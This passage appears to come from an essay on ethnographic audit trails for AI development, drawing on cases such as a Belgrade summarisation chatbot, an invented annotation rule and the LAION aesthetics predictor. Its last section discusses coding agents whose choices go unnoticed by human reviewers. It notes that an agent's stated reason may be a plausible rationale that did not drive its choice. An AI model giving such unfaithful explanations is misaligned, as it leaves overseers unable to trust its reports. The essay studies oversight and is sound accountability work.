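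The foundation's director had been thinking about such software since 1992, when he wrote a thesis on a program for assigning legal responsibility after international environmental accidents. He later argued that a computer could take over any routine activity that someone could describe logically. He therefore wanted the system to do the whole job, from recording to published report, and the team had to break reporting down into steps. These steps did not include looking things up, emailing panellists or consulting colleagues, which human reporters also do.

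The team's manager saw a conference session as a set of conversations, so the team consulted a linguist, who divided conversations into questions and answers. A debater then taught the team to treat each answer as an argument with key points and supporting facts. The team instructed the system to extract these for each speaker.

The foundation's lead reporter, however, had covered the Internet Governance Forum for years and cared only about what was new, so the team began researching ways to compare each year's sessions with earlier ones. Wu drew flowcharts of how a panel discussion usually goes, based on the few he had attended, and wrote a script to make a summarising model follow them.

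Someone reading the finished summaries would see no trace of these decisions. Wu doesn't say where the linguist or the debater came from, and their advice seems to reflect their professions more than any national culture, since debaters in any country look for arguments. The format could still put some speakers at a disadvantage. Suppose a delegate says that her government will study a proposal "with great interest", and colleagues from her region recognise this as a refusal. A system designed to extract points and facts would probably miss the refusal or report it as support. Researchers could test this by asking diplomats from several countries to mark what the summaries had left out. Wu didn't do this or compare summaries made with and without the debater's advice, so his case shows that personal and professional outlooks can shape a design but only suggests how a cultural outlook might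 do so.

### A performance problem or an ethical one?

The chatbot relied on retrieval. Software split the transcripts into passages and converted each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar lists. When a user asked what the United States had said about cybersecurity, the software found the passages closest to the question and gave them to a language model, which wrote the answer.

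The manager worried about passages whose meaning depends on facts outside them. His example was a sentence reporting that Donald Trump wants a wall on the southern border. If Trump was president at the time, the sentence probably gives the official American position. Otherwise, it gives his own opinion. The passage may not show whether he was president, so the chatbot could present a politician's opinion as a country's policy. The team added a button that showed users the passages used for an answer, and in December 2023 it began a new round of experiments on retrieval.

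The manager described all this as a matter of system performance. Wu considers it an ethical problem because the chatbot could mislead people about a country's position. He concludes that every design decision is both technical and ethical.

The manager found the fault and worked on it without calling it ethical, so the label made little difference here. It would matter more for a fault that performance tests don't detect, such as a lost refusal that the people who wrote the test had also missed. Wu's conclusion that every decision is ethical also makes his proposal harder to carry out, because the ethnographer needs some other way to choose which decisions to write down. Wu says she would need enough experience with developers and code to sense which choices are significant.

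### What the trail would record

An ordinary audit trail is a log of the steps taken to develop a system. Aircraft designers keep such logs, and programmers use tools such as GitHub that record every change to a file. Wu thinks these logs record too little about why people made a change. He wants a social scientist, ethicist or anthropologist inside the team to keep a second trail, in date order, of the options people considered, their arguments and who had the power to decide. This person would report to the team from time to time. Auditors would later use the trail as evidence of how the team had interpreted a principle, or to identify risks that no principle covers.

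Wu gives no sample entry. The one below is for an invented company that is writing instructions for annotators.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and file | 14 May, annotator instructions, version 6, rule 12 |
| Decision | If an answer drafts a refusal, prefer the draft that says no in its first sentence |
| People present | Policy lead (decided), two engineers, manager of the annotators in Manila |
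| Alternatives | Judge each draft by its setting; have no rule |
| Reason given | Annotators disagreed too often, and hedged refusals had confused testers in Texas |
| Disagreement | The Manila manager said the rule would sound rude in a letter to an older relative. Nobody replied |
| Ethnographer's reading | The team treats directness as good manners everywhere |
| Possible test | Have annotators repeat 500 comparisons without rule 12 |

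Suppose users in the Philippines later complain that the chatbot writes brusque letters. An auditor could search the trail for politeness and find rule 12. The entry shows only that the team adopted the rule, but the auditor could run the suggested test to measure its effect. If annotators had chosen the direct refusal 80% of the time with the rule but choose it only 55% of the time without it, the rule has changed the training data considerably. By the formula for preference tuning, with β = 0.2 and a chatbot that starts out equally likely to give either reply, training on the data collected with the rule would produce direct refusals 99.9% of the time, compared with 73% for the data collected without it.

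*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes software that could store such entries, although it doesn't cite Wu. The prototype logs training runs automatically and prompts staff to record approvals and exceptions, with the person responsible, the reason and the scope. Each entry carries a hash, a short code calculated from its text and the previous entry's hash. If somebody edits an old entry, the codes no longer match, so the change can be detected. The codes can't show whether the ethnographer understood the meeting, and the policy lead's own record of approving rule 12 might leave out the objection from Manila.

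### Datasheets and data ethnography

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a less demanding option, the datasheet, in which the makers of a dataset explain why and how they made it. Writing one can lead developers to notice ethical problems. But Ojewale and colleagues point out that such documents record only a single moment. A datasheet for the invented company's comparisons might quote rule 12 but would probably not mention the argument about it.

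Developers also leave a lot out. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) examined what developers of code-writing models disclose about ethical sourcing. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 when they read only each model's main document, and 2.82 when they followed its references. Even then, they found little about social and labour matters.

Lindsay Poirier teaches data scientists to study their own profession. Students in Poirier's Data Ethnography course at Smith College write thick descriptions of places where people work with data, such as a hackathon. One of Poirier's own examples is from a mailing list for engineers who set standards for web data. In 2016 someone proposed replacing "same as", a label telling software that two records refer to one thing, with "same same but different". Others suggested "is kinda like" and "sometimes same as". Poirier was taken aback, then noticed that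 it was 1 April. An ordinary log would store these emails as proposals to change a standard, but a reader who knew how long the engineers had argued about sameness would recognise a joke and some real doubt that anyone could define the term precisely.

Poirier wants standards bodies to publish the assumptions and debates behind their work. Publishing these costs much less than placing an ethnographer in every team, and no company has to admit an outsider. But insiders tend to overlook what all their colleagues take for granted, which is a good reason to have an outsider keep the record in at least a few teams.

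### An unrecorded choice about beauty

The best evidence that recording developers' decisions would be useful comes from the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, whose developers didn't keep such a record. The predictor scores the beauty of images from 1 to 10, and the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained its earliest versions on pictures selected with it. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. They were mostly paintings, prints and photographs by Western or Japanese artists, and none came from the museum's Islamic or Egyptian departments or from the one that covers Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas.

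The researchers then tried to find out how the predictor became this way, using trace ethnography, which reconstructs events from the documents people leave behind. They followed an old chat message to an unlisted video by Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of LAION, the non-profit behind the predictor. In it, he explains that he gave three collections of rated images equal weight because of his "subjective taste", and that he can no longer find some of the code. About 60% of the images came from an English-language photography contest site. AI enthusiasts had rated the rest, and the documentation for one collection includes a warning that its raters were largely WEIRD. Developers have nevertheless used the predictor as a general measure of quality, so a written warning does not guarantee that anyone will act on it.

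This is a clearer case of cultural bias than the one in Belgrade, although Taylor and colleagues' museum results have a second explanation. A program trained mainly on photographs may undervalue pots and statues from anywhere. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score of any department, and only one of 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects scored 6.5 or higher.

If someone had recorded the alternatives Schuhmann tried, researchers could retrain the predictor on them and see which scores changed. Taylor and colleagues still don't know why he chose those three collections, and they warn that searching documents can't replace observing and interviewing people.

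### Cost, secrecy and being watched

AstraZeneca's audit took about 2,000 person-hours. One ethnographer working full time would put in roughly as many in a year and cover a single team. Wu accepts that his method is expensive and thinks it most valuable in new, fast-moving or high-stakes fields, such as health and law. He also says nobody has tested it. Leaving the record to developers would save money, but it might not get written. Tietz, Sokolskaya and Walsh (2024), who worked on documentation at the software company Remesh, note that documentation often comes second to writing code when time is short.

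Confidentiality is another obstacle. Wu couldn't publish most of the technical material he worked with, and he noticed that people with better programming skills got more access. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company could keep its log private and publish signed references to the entries, along with a few harmless details. An outside auditor could then check that an entry existed and that nobody had altered it, but would still need the company's permission to read it.

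Being watched also changes what people do. Wu hopes that the ethnographer will get developers to discuss ethics more often, which could well improve the product, but the trail would then record an unusually thoughtful team. Rheams (2024), a researcher at the software company Atlassian, studied how staff used an AI assistant at a time when people saw AI as a threat to customer service jobs. Rheams also advised senior managers, which made it harder to observe staff.

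Giving auditors access to the notes could make people even more guarded. Forsythe's colleagues on the migraine project might not have confided in her if a regulator could have read her notes. An ethnographer could leave private conversations out of the auditors' version and record that someone objected without saying who. That would protect the staff but make it harder for auditors to check what happened.

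Companies may also ignore a narrative record. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists and found that some ethics work had gained legitimacy by relying on automation and numbers. This is a practical reason to attach a test to each important entry, as in the example of rule 12.

No company is known to have adopted ethnographic audit trails. *Through the Praxis Lens* (2025), a symposium paper that cites Wu, recommends embedding an ethnographer throughout a system's life, but this is another proposal, not a case of adoption. A sensible trial would place ethnographers in a few teams but not in similar ones, then give all the finished systems to auditors. If the auditors found no more faults in systems with a trail than in those without, the ethnographers' time would have been better spent elsewhere.

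### When an AI agent makes the choice

Wu could follow the Belgrade team's decisions because people discussed them. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Claude's share had reached 90% by early November, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Google's chief executive said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In June, Anthropic's engineers still chose the work, reviewed the changes and decided what to merge, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). But with eight times as much code to review, they probably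 look less closely at each line.

People chose the 99% language threshold for the web corpus C4. Suppose an engineer now asks an agent to "clean these pages and keep the English ones", and the agent chooses the 99% threshold itself. The code runs and the engineer approves it. Nobody has discussed how the threshold affects bilingual writers, so an ethnographer observing the team would have no discussion to record. An approval log would list the engineer as approving a choice she may not have noticed.

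For such a choice, the trail should include the engineer's exact instruction, the version of the agent, the files it had read, who approved the code and what that person checked. If the agent explains why it chose 99%, the entry should mark this as the agent's explanation, because a model can produce a plausible reason that did not affect its choice.

One advantage of studying agents is that a developer who has saved the instruction, the files and the model version can run the agent again, whereas nobody can repeat the Belgrade meetings. If the agent chose a 99% threshold in 18 of 20 runs, the choice would be typical of the model rather than an accident (the true rate would probably lie between 68% and 99%), and other teams using that agent may well have the same filter. The developer could then add to the instruction that many of the writers mix English with Hindi or Yoruba, and see whether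 the agent lowers the threshold.

The ethnographer would still be needed, for example to observe how engineers phrase their instructions and which changes they approve without reading. She couldn't read thousands of changes a day, so a company might use a language model to pick out the ones that carry cultural assumptions. But that model could share the agent's defaults and skip the 99% threshold as ordinary good practice, so she should also read a random sample of the changes it did not pick.
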